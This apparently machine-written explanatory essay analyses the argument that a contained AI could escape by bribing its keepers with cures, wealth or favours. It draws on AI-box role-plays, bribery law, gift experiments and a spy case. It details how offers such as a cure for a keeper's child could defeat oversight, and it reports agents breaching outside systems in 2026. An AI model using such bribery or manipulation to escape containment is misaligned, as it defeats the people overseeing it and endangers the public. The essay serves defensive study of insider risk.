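# Bribery of AI keepers with cures, wealth and personal favours

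## The argument and the people it is about

The bribery argument in AI safety writing holds that a capable AI under human control could escape by bribing one of the people who guard it. Employers have always had to worry that trusted staff will sell access, but an AI would be a new kind of buyer, one that might be able to offer a cure for a dying child, a fortune, or some likeness of a dead wife. The physicist Max Tegmark built a story about a bereaved keeper around the last of these. The keeper's employer has little to counter such offers with except a salary and the threat of dismissal. The risk depends partly on how capable the AI would be, but more on how people respond to bribes, and economists, psychologists, spy-catchers and prison officials have long collected evidence on that.

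### Contained AIs and their keepers

A *contained AI* is an AI system that can reach the outside world only as far as people permit. A *keeper* is a person who can widen a contained AI's access, approve its actions or stay silent about its conduct. *Release* means any breach of duty by a keeper that gives the AI more freedom than the keeper's employer has allowed.

The definition of release is deliberately wide. It includes opening an internet connection, approving a single transaction that the rules forbid, and leaving an alarming log entry out of a report. A company board's decision to put its AI on the open internet is not a release, even if it is a terrible mistake, because nobody has betrayed anyone.

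The older word for containment is boxing. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, describes it as isolating a powerful AI so that it cannot interact with the world, except for limited communication with a human liaison. This picture of one machine with one terminal and one guard fits the AI systems of 2026 poorly. Developers want their systems to write code, run experiments and use other software, so containment now consists of permissions that determine which networks the system may reach, which passwords it holds, which of its actions need a person's approval, and who reads the logs. Many people control some part of these permissions, and most of them would not think of themselves as guards.

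The staff who approve access are closest to the old picture. They issue credentials, set network rules and answer requests from AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They can give an AI a connection, more computing time, or approval for a request the rules say to refuse. Evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, and how much freedom it gets afterwards depends partly on what they write down, so an evaluator could free it by writing a mild report or skipping an experiment. Outside auditors see less of the system than either group, but a board or a regulator may rely on their signature, so an auditor could help the AI just by overlooking something.

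Silence is probably the easiest of these favours for the keeper to grant. It leaves little trace, and a person who has only failed to mention something can go on believing that he has done nothing. Early papers hardly discussed it because they treated the keeper as a guard who could let the AI out.

### What the early authors claimed

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, contains the best-known passage. The paper is about "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions. Armstrong repeated the passage in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he writes that an advanced oracle "can literally offer us the world". The offer includes public benefits (an end to poverty, hunger, war, disease and death) and private ones, "all personal trinkets we could want". He adds that the AI could guess each person's weaknesses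 and find the argument that makes freeing it look both moral and profitable. He argues that genuine altruism is no defence, since the AI has something to offer the altruist too.

Only the private half of that offer is a bribe, which here means a benefit offered to a person in return for breaking a duty owed to someone else. A keeper who frees an AI because it will save her son has taken a bribe, whereas one who frees it because she thinks it will end hunger has been persuaded by an argument, possibly a bad one, about what is good for everybody. A keeper can also have both motives, since a mother may well tell herself that the cure will reach other people's children too.

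Bloom and Multicore list four practical ways a boxed AI might persuade its liaison. Only one is a bribe, in which the AI offers its liberator enormous wealth, power and intelligence. The other three are claims about the public good. The AI might say that only it can prevent a species-wide catastrophe, or that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases. It might also predict a disaster and, once the disaster has happened, point out that it could have prevented it. Even where people discuss the problem most, they mention bribery only as one item in a list, and nobody there works out what the liberator would have to believe or give up.

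In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) looks more closely at the keeper's motives. He distinguishes an AI's escape from its voluntary release, and gives four reasons why people might release one: they want profit or fear a competitor, they think confining a mind is wrong, they are confident that the AI is safe, or they are desperate. For the last reason he draws on Miller (2012), who points out that a person close to death might free even a potentially dangerous AI. Miller thinks this would be rational for anybody who cared mainly about their own survival, because a small chance of being saved by the AI is better than near-certain death.

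Most of Sotala's reasons concern owners, who can free their own AI without breaking any duty to an employer. But the desperate person can also be an employee. Miller's case does not require the AI to be cunning or to open the negotiation, because a sick keeper can work out unaided what the AI might be able to do.

All of this is untested argument. To support the passage, Armstrong offers only his claim that most people can imagine three or four ways they would talk their own way out, and a set of role-playing games that test something else.

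### The argument in five premises

Put together from these sources, with the gaps filled in, the argument runs:

1. The AI can produce goods of great value to an individual that no employer supplies.
2. It can learn what a keeper wants and make the offer.
3. The keeper believes the offer.
4. For some keeper, the offer outweighs pay, punishment and conscience.
5. One or a few such keepers are enough.

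If all five hold together, for the same AI in the same building, some keeper releases the AI. Meeting all five at once is more demanding than it looks from the list. An AI may be able to design a treatment and still have no way to learn that the woman who approves its network requests has a sick father.

Premise 1 is about what the AI can do, and it leaves open when the keeper gets the goods. An AI might work out a cure while still confined and hand over the recipe, or it might only be able to promise a cure once it has laboratories and money. In the second case the keeper has to trust the AI to deliver later, so the argument depends heavily on premise 3.

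Premise 2 depends on how much the AI can say. Armstrong suggests limiting an oracle's output, in the extreme case to three answers (yes, no and undetermined), and expects that this would make a campaign of manipulation take considerably longer. A machine with only three answers seems unable to bargain over anything. He also suggests resetting the AI after each run to stop some kinds of long-term plan from forming. A reset would presumably also erase whatever the AI had learned about the person at the terminal.

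An AI restricted this tightly is not much use. Sotala describes commercial pressure to loosen the restrictions, because a firm whose competitors give their AI systems more room to act will want to do the same. He notes that financial companies already trusted trading software with enormous sums even though a glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. So the contained AIs worth worrying about are those that write at length, remember, and work with the same people for months, because people will want to build them.

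Premises 3 and 4 belong together, and a little notation shows why. Call the probability that the keeper gives to the AI's keeping its promise her *delivery credence*, *d*. Let *B* be what the benefit is worth to her, and *L* everything she expects to lose by accepting, guilt included. If she simply weighs one against the other, she accepts when

*d* × *B* > *L*.

A very large *B* can make up for a small *d*, which is Miller's point about the dying. His case is extreme, since a person with weeks to live has nearly everything to gain and cannot lose much salary or spend long in prison. For a healthy keeper with a good job and a family, *L* is large, so the AI needs to be both generous and believable. The inequality also shows that premise 4 assumes the keeper weighs gains against losses at all. Someone who regards her duty as not for sale doesn't make the calculation. The early authors make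 claims about how many people are really like that, and whether they stay like that when the benefit is a child's life, but they do not investigate either question.

Premise 5 is much more about the organisation than the AI. If any one of fifty people can release the system alone, the argument needs only one of them to be willing to take a bribe. If release takes three people acting together, it needs three, and each of them has to expect the other two to keep quiet.

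### Why the AI-box role-plays do not settle it

People who discuss this subject almost always mention the games that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played a boxed AI, another person played the gatekeeper, and they talked by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused to release him, Yudkowsky paid. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games, and treats this as evidence of what a far more capable machine could do.

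The rules that Yudkowsky published record the first two games. He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for a stake of $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Little is known about the other three. According to *AI-Box Experiment*, a fan-made account, he agreed to them after a "tempting wager" that he found hard to refuse, so the stakes may have been much higher than the $10 that Armstrong mentions. The same account reports that he won one and lost two. If that score is right, both of the first two gatekeepers gave in. Justin Corwin later played 26 games of the same kind. According to Bloom and Multicore, both men got out many times but not every time, though Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him, while Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit.

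These results are surprising, and they are some evidence about persuasion but almost none about bribery, because the rules exclude it. The person playing the AI may not offer any real-world consideration. Yudkowsky gives the example of promising the gatekeeper $100 after the game. Within the fiction, the AI may offer anything, even "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". A more recent player's report, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, states the same rule more plainly, with bribes off-limits. The only real money involved was a reason not to release the AI, since a gatekeeper who gave in lost ten or twenty dollars and got nothing for it.

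The published protocol either assumes or rules out each of the five premises. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply, "Here is one," and both sides must treat the cure as delivered, which grants premise 1. The AI player also supplies the results of any test, so the gatekeeper may not announce that the cure has killed the patients. This grants most of premise 3, though the gatekeeper may still say that he does not care. The rules settle premise 5 in advance by giving one gatekeeper sole power over the decision and barring him from consulting friends.

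The game's most important rule, which gets little attention, is that the gatekeeper has "the actual right to let the AI out, socially, not just the physical ability". Yudkowsky included it to keep the game about changing a mind. He remarks that a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but he wanted to leave that question aside. Bribery, however, concerns people like the janitor, who can let the AI out but have no right to. A gatekeeper who has that right betrays no one by using it, so letting the AI out in the game is not a release as defined above.

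The fact that sensible people open the box for nothing in a game doesn't show that they would do so to save a daughter's life, because the gatekeepers in the game weren't risking anything. Nobody was going to lose a job, face a prosecutor or endanger the public by typing a sentence in a chat window. The game removes both the real bribe and the real penalty, and we can't tell which would have weighed more.

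Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The players keep the conversations secret, and he took on only people who argued for boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, an unrepresentative and perhaps overconfident sample. He also listed variants for other people to try. In one, the gatekeeper is able to free the AI but has no right to. In another, several gatekeepers may act only in unison, the AI can talk secretly with each of them, and each can report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or falsely. He said he did not have time for this second variant, but with a real reward added, it would be quite a good model of the bribery problem.

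### Whether an AI would need to bribe anyone

An obvious objection to the whole argument is that a capable AI would have little reason to bother with the staff. Corrupting a person is slow and risky, since the person may go straight to the security office. If the technical barriers have a flaw, the AI can escape through it instead.

Events in 2026 strengthen this objection. OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents likely carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and it published a technical report on the incident in August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that people had set up wrongly. In both cases the agents reached outside systems without a keeper's help. Human error contributed, at least in the Anthropic cases, but the problem was carelessness rather than corruption,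 and better pay or an oath would not have fixed the configuration.

Like hacking, deference to an AI's advice can make bribery unnecessary. Sotala describes an AI that stays formally contained but ends up in charge because the people who approve its advice lack the time or confidence to check it. Once a system has a record of being right, people get into the habit of following it, and an official who follows it to the letter can shift the blame when things go wrong.

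So bribery is probably not the most likely way for an AI to escape its limits at present. But the objection depends on technical containment staying bad, and many people are working to improve it. Armstrong, explaining why an oracle that might talk its way out should still be boxed, notes that a well-designed physical box would prevent it from escaping except through social engineering, that is, by influencing people. Technical improvements would therefore leave the people guarding the AI as its remaining way out. Armstrong does not want developers to stop at a physical box either, and warns against a plan that amounts to "pick the least corruptible gatekeeper we can find, and hope for the best".

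Better locks raise the share of the remaining danger that comes through people, but they do not make any keeper easier to bribe, and the total danger may well fall. Premise 1 could raise the total, because the AI systems behind the best locks will presumably be the most capable ones and so have the most to offer. If containment and capability improve together, a keeper in 2030 will be guarding a system that is less able to break out by force but can offer a far better cure.

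Safety planning has been slow to take this up, judging by one worked example. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to run) for a company called RobotCorp. The case assumes that the AI is misaligned and relies on monitoring and controls to catch whatever it tries. The reviewers reasoned that a scheming AI is somewhat like a disloyal employee, so they compared the case with guidance on human insiders from Britain's National Protective Security Authority. They were surprised that the case did not consider that the AI might have a malign influence over employees, make an already disloyal employee more skilled, or help an outsider get into the company's systems. They conclude that the risk can come from AI and humans working together, wittingly or unwittingly.

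The omission matters because monitoring and controls are only as good as the keepers who run them. However, this is only one safety case and may not represent the industry.

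## What makes an offer a bribe

An employer who wants keepers to refuse bribes has to be able to tell them what a bribe is. This is hard because an AI can do a keeper an enormous favour and ask for nothing, or ask her to betray her employer without offering her anything for herself.

### Three parties

A bribe involves three parties. The AI offers a benefit, the keeper breaks a duty in return, and the *principal*, to whom she owed that duty, is wronged. For most keepers the principal is an employer. For a government evaluator it is the state, and for an outside auditor it is partly the public, because strangers rely on the auditor's signature.

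The offer is a bribe whether or not the keeper accepts it. The benefit does not have to be money. The AI also does not have to intend to deliver it, so a false promise of a cure is a bribe as well as a lie.

A keeper can have several principals who want different things. Suppose a laboratory is hiding a dangerous test result from a regulator, and its AI offers an engineer money to send the regulator the result. She would be breaking a promise to her employer, but employers can't oblige their staff to conceal a crime, so it isn't clear that she would be breaking any duty. Such cases will be rare, but a keeper who wanted the money would have a motive to believe hers was one of them.

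A proposal is a bribe if accepting it would leave the keeper better off than she could expect beforehand, and a threat if refusing it would leave her worse off than that. If an AI has found a cure for her son and will exchange it only for a release, it has made her an offer. If it already supplies the drug that keeps him alive and then makes the next dose depend on her help, most people would call that a threat, although the boy dies in both cases if she refuses.

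Deception differs from bribery because a deceived keeper does not know that she is breaking a duty. If the AI tricks her into believing that her manager has approved a connection, a phone call to the manager would prevent the mistake. A bribed keeper knows what she is doing, so checking the facts won't stop her.

### Curing everyone, or one stranger

Suppose the AI promises a keeper that it will cure everyone's diseases if she releases it, and she does. Like the keeper who hopes to end hunger, she has acted mainly on an argument about the public good, although the cures would reach her too. Her employer could have weighed the same argument, and she wronged the employer by making a decision she had no authority to make.

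When a keeper has released an AI that promised cures, one test of her motive is whether she would still have released it if the cures were going to reach everybody except her and the people she loves. If she would not have, the promise worked on her as a bribe. Nobody else can be confident of the answer, and she may not know it herself.

Suppose the keeper has read about a sick child in another country and cannot stop thinking about her, and the AI offers to cure the child in return for its release. The offer is a bribe even though the keeper would get nothing she could spend or keep, because the AI has attached a condition to something this particular keeper wants. As Armstrong remarks, the AI has something to offer the altruist too.

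There is no sharp boundary between curing one stranger and curing everyone, and an offer to cure a whole village falls somewhere in between. A rough test is whether the keeper could present the AI's reason to her employer as a reason for the employer to act. A board could at least discuss "It will cure everyone", while "It will cure the girl I read about" mostly explains why this keeper is tempted.

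The distinction matters because the two offers need different defences. Paying a keeper more does not help her resist an argument about all the sick people in the world. If she finds such an argument convincing, she needs someone with authority to take it to, and she needs to believe that person will listen.

### The cure for cancer in a message from space

The same cure can be a bribe or an open trade, depending on who receives the offer. Hippke and Learned (2018) describe both cases in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, a paper on whether people could safely read a long message from another civilisation. In their scenario, the message contains an AI, and a small group within a government decides to keep it secret and run it on an isolated computer on the moon, with remote-controlled fusion bombs ready to end the experiment.

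Hippke and Learned imagine an AI that offers researchers a cure for cancer in exchange for a 10% increase in its computing capacity. They think it would appear rational to accept, but they worry that the researchers would then have begun a trade with no clear limit. The cure might turn out to be blueprints for tiny robots that nobody understands, and somebody would have to decide whether to build them. Hippke and Learned also imagine the AI talking at night to a guard whose daughter is dying of cancer, and offering him the cure for something small in return.

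The offer to the researchers is not a bribe if they have the authority to grant the extra capacity. They can discuss the offer with each other and refuse it. It may be a terrible bargain, but accepting it would betray nobody. The guard has no such authority, so he would be trading something that belongs to the government for the cure.

An open trade can still breach a duty at a higher level. If a company's board gave its AI wider access that a regulator had forbidden, in exchange for a cure, the company would wrong the state. A director whose daughter needed the cure would also have a conflict of interest, and should leave the room for the vote.

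Refusing an open trade may make a private one more tempting. Once the government has turned down the cure, the guard knows that it may exist and that his employer has decided his daughter will not have it. An open route to medical help for keepers' families might reduce the temptation.

Hippke and Learned go on to imagine leaks, a cult, and perhaps a majority of voters who want the AI released. They conclude that if the chance of escape in any single period is above zero, the AI will get out at some point. If the chance is the same every month, at *p*, the probability of at least one escape in *n* months is

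1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A 1% chance each month therefore adds up to about 70% over ten years. But the chance could change over time, and the keepers could use their bombs to end the experiment sooner. Hippke and Learned rely on earlier writers, including Armstrong, for the claim that an AI could talk its way past its keepers, so their story illustrates the bribery argument without adding evidence for it. They strongly encourage people to read the message because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large.

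### When the AI asks for nothing

An AI that cures a keeper's child and asks for nothing in return has not bribed her, because it has set no condition. But few employers would be happy to leave her in charge of its network access afterwards, and some experimental evidence supports their caution.

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, studied gifts that sway a person's decisions at someone else's expense. Schmidt had known of such gifts since he was young, because his father worked for a chemical company that invited farmers' buying agents to the Cologne carnival and put them up in a hotel. "It's not a direct bribe," Schmidt said in *You owe me* (2017), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, but he thought it appealed very strongly to people's wish to return a favour. According to the summary, 740 students took part in the experiment. The detailed figures that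 follow are from an earlier working paper, Malmendier and Schmidt (2012), which had 356.

In the experiment, a student playing the decision maker bought one of two products for another student, the client. She earned a fixed wage of 20 tokens a round and had instructions to choose the product that was best for the client. Each product was a lottery with two equally likely payoffs, so she could compare them easily. The producer whose product she bought earned 16 tokens, and his rival earned nothing.

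Before the producers knew how good their products were, one of them received an extra token. He could keep it or pass it on to the decision maker, in which case the experimenters doubled it. Everyone got new anonymous partners in each of the 20 rounds. Neither the producers nor the client found out which product the decision maker had bought in any round, so she could gain nothing by returning the favour.

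When gifts were impossible, decision makers bought this producer's product 34.2% of the time. When he gave them the two tokens, the figure rose to 67.9%. When he could have given them but didn't, it fell to 21.2%. The gift worked even when his product was clearly bad for the client, paying six tokens less on average than the rival's and offering no advantage to either cautious or risk-seeking clients. Decision makers who had received a gift still bought it almost half the time.

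Almost all the decision makers believed that the producer had given the gift to influence them. They also estimated accurately how often they had chosen the client's preferred product (64.0% of rounds, compared with a true figure of 63.9%). They were more willing to repay a favour when the client was paying for it. In another version of the experiment, where they bought for themselves, fewer than 5% chose the much worse product after a gift.

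A keeper's employer might require her to declare any gift from the AI. When Malmendier and Schmidt let the client see who gave what and which product the decision maker bought, decision makers behaved much as they did when the client couldn't see this. Sharing the client's profits with them reduced the effect of the gift, but clients offered to share in only 30% of cases. When a client could have shared profits but did not, decision makers who had received a gift bought the much worse product almost 70% of the time.

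Tripling the gift made it less effective, and decision makers then favoured the giver only 50% of the time. The paper suggests that people are more likely to expect a larger gift, and that they reward a favour less when they expect it. This explanation should not reassure an employer much, because a cure for a keeper's child would be both very large and unexpected.

These results may not carry over to keepers. The decision makers were students handling small sums, and they were repaying another student who would earn 16 tokens from the sale. Some keepers may feel no more grateful to an AI than to a search engine, while others may feel they owe it something after months of working with it. The harm to the client was also small compared with the harm a release might do. In the online appendix to Malmendier and Schmidt's published article, an added treatment made the giver's product worse by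 16 tokens, so that buying it cost the client nearly everything. The regressions show no sign that a gift helped the giver in that treatment. It added only 120 decisions, but the result suggests that gratitude sways people less when they can see that somebody else will be badly hurt.

A keeper often can't see that. Approving one more connection may look harmless, and a grateful keeper would probably start with something that small. Employers therefore have a good reason to forbid gifts from a contained AI, and to reassign any keeper who has received one, even though the gift wasn't a bribe.

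### When the keeper asks first

A keeper with a sick father might ask the AI what it would do for his father if he widened its access. If the AI agrees to help on those terms, the bargain is a bribe, just as if the AI had proposed it. If it refuses, there is no bribe, but the keeper has still tried to sell access that wasn't his to sell. An employer who monitors only the AI's messages for offers would miss the keeper's proposal.

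Under Britain's *Bribery Act 2010*, a person commits an offence by requesting, agreeing to receive or accepting "a financial or other advantage", intending that somebody will perform a duty improperly as a result. The father's request is therefore as serious as an acceptance, even if the AI never replies or provides the cure.

### The law when the briber is not a person

Bribery laws usually provide for two offenders, one who gives and one who takes. Under Britain's Bribery Act, only "a person" can commit the offence of bribing. An AI is not a person in law, so the offence does not fit an AI that makes an offer on its own initiative. A human who used the AI to make the offer could be guilty, since the Act also covers indirect offers.

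The taker's offence does not mention a giver. On a plain reading, a keeper who accepts a cure from an AI in return for releasing it is guilty even though nobody is guilty of bribing him. Nothing in the wording requires an advantage to come from a person, though a defence lawyer might argue that it must. A cure would probably count as an "other advantage". The official notes on the Act's first section leave the phrase's meaning to the common sense of whoever decides the facts, and few juries would deny that saving a man's father is an advantage to him.

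The Act covers private employees, as most keepers at AI companies are. It applies to anything a person does in the course of employment if others expect the person to act in good faith or impartially, or if the job puts the person in a position of trust. According to the official notes on section 3, the purpose was to treat public functions and selected private ones equally. Failing to act can also be improper performance, so the Act also covers a keeper who takes a reward for leaving an alarming entry out of a report.

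The Act may go further than the definition of a bribe used here in two respects. First, the advantage can be for "another person", which easily includes the sick child abroad. It might even include the whole of humanity. A keeper who released an AI in exchange for universal cures could then be guilty of an offence, even though she had acted on an argument and not on a bribe as defined here. Second, the Act makes it an offence to accept an advantage when accepting it is itself improper, even if the person doesn't realise it is. If a reasonable person would expect a keeper to take nothing from the AI she guards, a mother who accepts an unconditional cure for her child may be committing an offence, and a clear written rule would at least warn her of this.

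The main US federal statute, *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (18 U.S.C. 201), is narrower. It forbids a public official to demand, seek or accept "anything of value", for himself or anyone else, in return for violating his official duty. This offence does not mention a giver either, so a federal employee who released an AI for a cure would probably be guilty. He could face up to fifteen years in prison and a fine of up to three times the value of the bribe, so a court would have to decide what the cure was worth. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, covers an official who accepts something because of an official act, even without a bargain.

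"Public official" includes people acting for the federal government in an official function, so the statute may cover an outside evaluator who tests a model on the government's behalf. It does not cover an ordinary employee of an AI company. Other American laws, such as state laws against commercial bribery, may cover that employee, but whether they apply to a bribe from an AI would depend on how each law describes the giver.

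The United Nations Convention against Corruption leaves a similar gap. Countries that join it must make it a crime for a public official to solicit or accept an undue advantage in return for acting, or failing to act, in their official duties. Countries only have to "consider" doing the same for people who work in private companies. The convention also requires countries to make companies liable for taking part in corruption, but this helps little when the AI's owner is the victim.

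The convention obliges countries to enable their courts, as far as possible, to confiscate the proceeds of corruption, or property of the same value. A court can take back wealth but not a cure. It also can't imprison the AI, so any deterrence from criminal law has to work on the keeper.

A person who offers a bribe commits a crime even if the other person refuses it. If an AI makes the offer on its own initiative and the keeper refuses, probably nobody has committed a bribery offence, and the keeper may have no crime to report to the police. Whether anyone else learns of the offer then depends on the employer's rules and whether the keeper follows them.

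## A cure for the keeper or someone the keeper loves

Writers who imagine a bribed keeper usually include someone who is ill. Hippke and Learned gave their guard a daughter with cancer, and Miller wrote about people close to death. Money might be easier for an AI to provide than a cure, but illness changes the keeper's position in ways that money does not.

A keeper who turns down a fortune this month loses little by thinking about it until next year, but a keeper whose child has weeks to live has to decide before she can check much about the offer or wait for the temptation to pass. Someone who wants money can also get some of it by changing jobs or selling a house, whereas no raise or bonus can substitute for a cure.

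A completed cure is an *irrevocable benefit*, meaning one that nobody can take back. A keeper's cured child stays well whatever happens to the keeper, which weakens every penalty that works by taking things away. It also weakens the AI's leverage over the keeper, who could report the bribe to the security office without risking the child's health. A keeper whose child needed a new dose from the AI every month would hesitate to do so.

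A cure may matter most because it can ease the keeper's guilt, which is one of the losses that make up *L* in the inequality *d* × *B* > *L*. Someone who sells access for money knows that other people would condemn him, but a father who trades it for his daughter's cure may believe that any decent parent would do the same. The offer can therefore raise *B* and lower *L* at once, and might tempt people whom no sum of money would move.

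Almost any keeper could use money, but a cure tempts only those who are ill or who love someone who is. Most keepers will probably be in that position at some point in their careers, but few are in any given month.

### Stealing a drug for a dying wife

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who began studying moral development in 1958, asked people about a man called Heinz. Heinz's wife is dying, and her doctors think one drug, a form of radium, would save her. The druggist who discovered it paid $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz borrows from everyone he knows but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later, and the druggist refuses because he wants to make money from his discovery. So Heinz breaks into the laboratory and steals the drug.

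Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz was right, and why. His theory classifies them by their reasons and treats the verdict as unimportant, so an employer can't use the dilemma to estimate what share of people would steal. It is more useful for learning what reasons they might give.

Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, from fear of punishment to universal principles, and each stage has arguments on both sides. At the lowest stage, Heinz may steal the drug because it is worth only $200 and he offered to pay, or must not because he will go to prison. Around the middle, he should steal it because a good husband would, or should not because he has done everything the law allows and nobody can blame him. At the highest, he should steal it because a life matters more than property, or should not because other people may need the drug just as badly.

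Hiring thoughtful, morally serious keepers therefore isn't enough to prevent this kind of bribery. They can find a principled reason to accept a cure as well as to refuse one.

Comparing a keeper to Heinz flatters the keeper, however. Heinz steals from the man who is overcharging him, owes that man only what anyone owes a shopkeeper, and could repay him one day. In the bribery argument, the AI has the drug and sets the terms, so it corresponds to the druggist. For the story to match, Heinz would have to be the night watchman at the town bank, and the druggist would have to want the vault left open in exchange for the drug.

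His wife is just as ill in this version, but saving her would now harm the depositors, who have done nothing to her. Somebody who excuses the burglary can therefore consistently condemn the watchman. If the watchman is an AI's keeper, the depositors are everyone the AI might harm. The argument that other lives count as much as his wife's is fairly weak against a man who steals one dose, but it is strong against the keeper.

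### Selling a duty and choosing between two lives

Some people refuse to put a price on certain things. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a value sacred when a community treats it as so important that nobody may trade it for ordinary goods. Giving up a sacred value for money is a *taboo* trade-off, while choosing between two sacred values, such as one life and another, is a *tragic* one. They write that "To compare is to destroy", meaning that in a taboo trade-off even thinking about the price does damage.

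For their first experiment, they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political groups. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as buying a house or paying a doctor, and nine taboo ones. The taboo ones included buying votes or human organs, and paying someone else to serve one's prison sentence or military service. On a scale from 1 to 7, average outrage was 4.48 at the taboo deals and 2.68 at the ordinary ones. Libertarians were the exception and hardly minded the taboo deals, although the study identified only 12 of them.

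Several of those taboo deals involve selling a public duty, so a keeper who sees her job as one would probably find an offer of cash insulting. Tetlock and colleagues also asked the students whether they would help a campaign against the sale of adoption rights. Mainstream liberals and conservatives were more willing to help if they had already judged the taboo deals (5.68 and 5.46 out of 7) than if the question came first (4.35 and 4.48). People may have felt tainted by the deals and wanted to make up for it, though the list may also have just made such sales seem more likely to become legal.

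In the second experiment, 228 participants each read a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In half the versions, he could either pay for a $1,000,000 liver transplant for Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other half, he had one liver and had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick boy of six. The stories also varied in which choice he made and whether he decided quickly or after long thought. Average outrage at Robert, again out of 7, was as follows.

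| Robert's choice | He saved Johnny | He chose the alternative | He decided quickly | He decided slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the hospital's other needs | 2.45 | 5.41 | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Johnny or the other boy | 3.72 | 3.81 | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Participants thought worse of Robert for deliberating at length when he was choosing between Johnny and money, but better of him for it when the choice was between Johnny and another child. Their outrage was highest when he agonised and then kept the money (5.71) and lowest when he saved Johnny at once (1.51). When he hesitated before saving Johnny, outrage rose to 3.43, even though he had done what most people thought right.

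This suggests that an employer gets some protection against bribes of money without having to do anything. A keeper who feels that her duty is not for sale will want to refuse at once, and will be ashamed of having considered the offer. An offer to save her son removes some or all of that protection, depending on what she thinks her duty is for.

If she believes that strangers' lives depend on containing the AI, she faces something like Robert's choice between two boys. She can think it over for days without feeling corrupt, and may expect people to forgive her whichever way she decides. If she sees containment as a clause in her employment contract, she is more like Robert with the million dollars. Her son's life is then the only sacred thing at stake, and refusing the AI would feel shameful, because she would be letting him die for the company's network rules. Employers therefore make a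 mistake when they present containment to staff as company policy, because keepers need to understand whom the rules protect.

The keeper's colleagues may judge her in the same way. Participants also rated whether Robert should lose his job or be punished, and whether they would end a friendship with him over the decision. They were harshest when he took a long time and chose the money, and much more lenient when he struggled to choose between two children. A colleague who would report a keeper for selling access might therefore keep quiet if she had traded it for a cure for her son.

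Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off when somebody has redescribed it as routine or tragic. A principled person needs that redescription before considering an offer of money, but hardly needs it for an offer of a cure, because a life really is at stake.

Applying the experiments to keepers goes well beyond what they tested. None of the stories set a life against a duty, and the two boys in the tragic version were deliberately alike, whereas a keeper would weigh one child she knows against an uncertain harm to many people. The participants were also judging a stranger and had nothing to lose themselves. Tetlock and colleagues point out that people's choices may not match what they say is beyond price. Keepers might be less principled about money than the students sounded, or more steadfast about their duty when a relative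 is ill than the hospital story suggests.

### The Soviet officer whose son fell ill

Dmitri Polyakov was a trusted man who, by one account, changed sides over a sick child. He was an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, and began spying for the United States in 1961 while working at the United Nations in New York. Victor Cherkashin, a former KGB officer, suggested that Polyakov was bitter because the Soviet leadership would not let him take his eldest son, who had polio, to a New York hospital. The boy died, and in Cherkashin's account Polyakov approached the Americans soon afterwards.

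The Americans who worked with him explained it differently. Shannon interviewed several of them for *Death of The Perfect Spy* (1994). One thought his motives went back to the Second World War, because he compared what he had fought for with the corruption he later saw in Moscow. Another said he feared the Soviets would win the Cold War unless he helped. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer who joined the case in 1967, was asked directly about his reasons in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998). She replied that he loved Russia and distrusted its leaders, and she did not mention a child.

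Some evidence for this dates from before he changed sides. John Mabey, who supervised the FBI squad that handled the first contact, recalls in the National Security Archive's *Interview with John Mabey* (1998) that an informant had noticed Polyakov making anti-Communist remarks at a social evening. Eva Dillon, whose father ran Polyakov for the CIA in New Delhi, interviewed Polyakov's surviving sons for a book. The American Scholar's *I Will Die a Russian*, a review of that book, describes Polyakov as a patriot who was sick of Soviet hypocrisy and brutality and feared a catastrophic war.

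The boy's death is easier to believe than the motive. Polyakov had three children and outlived one of them, and Mabey remembers him in New York with a wife and two sons. These details fit Cherkashin's story but don't explain why Polyakov turned. A KGB man might prefer to think that a colleague betrayed the country out of grief, while CIA officers might prefer to remember a man of principle. Polyakov could have acted out of both grief and principle, since a government that refuses to let a sick boy travel gives his father a good reason to hate it.

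Even Polyakov's loyalty is in some doubt. Tennent Bagley, a former CIA counterintelligence officer, argued that Polyakov was still loyal to Moscow when he first contacted the FBI, in which case his stated reasons were part of an act. *The Spy Who Kept the Cold War From Boiling Over* (Blakemore, 2019) reports that senior intelligence officials maintain he was genuine.

Even if Cherkashin was right, nobody bribed Polyakov with a cure. His son was already dead, and Shannon reports that Polyakov accepted no more than $3,000 a year, mostly as power tools, fishing gear and shotguns. His grievance would have been against the employer that had refused to help. The case is therefore poor evidence that a cure can work as a bribe, but it may show that by blocking a child's treatment, an employer can turn a loyal officer against it before anybody has offered him anything.

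Fear of punishment did not stop him either. Grimes says he knew from the start that the Soviets would shoot him if they caught him. He went on passing secrets until Moscow recalled him in 1980. The Soviets executed him in 1988, after two Americans spying for Moscow gave him away.

### How far AI is from a private cure

In 2026, AI helps medicine mainly with steps toward a treatment. Researchers use it to predict the shapes of proteins and to propose molecules that might become drugs, and doctors use it to help read scans. The bribery argument requires an AI that could go much further and produce a finished cure for one particular person, on demand and in secret.

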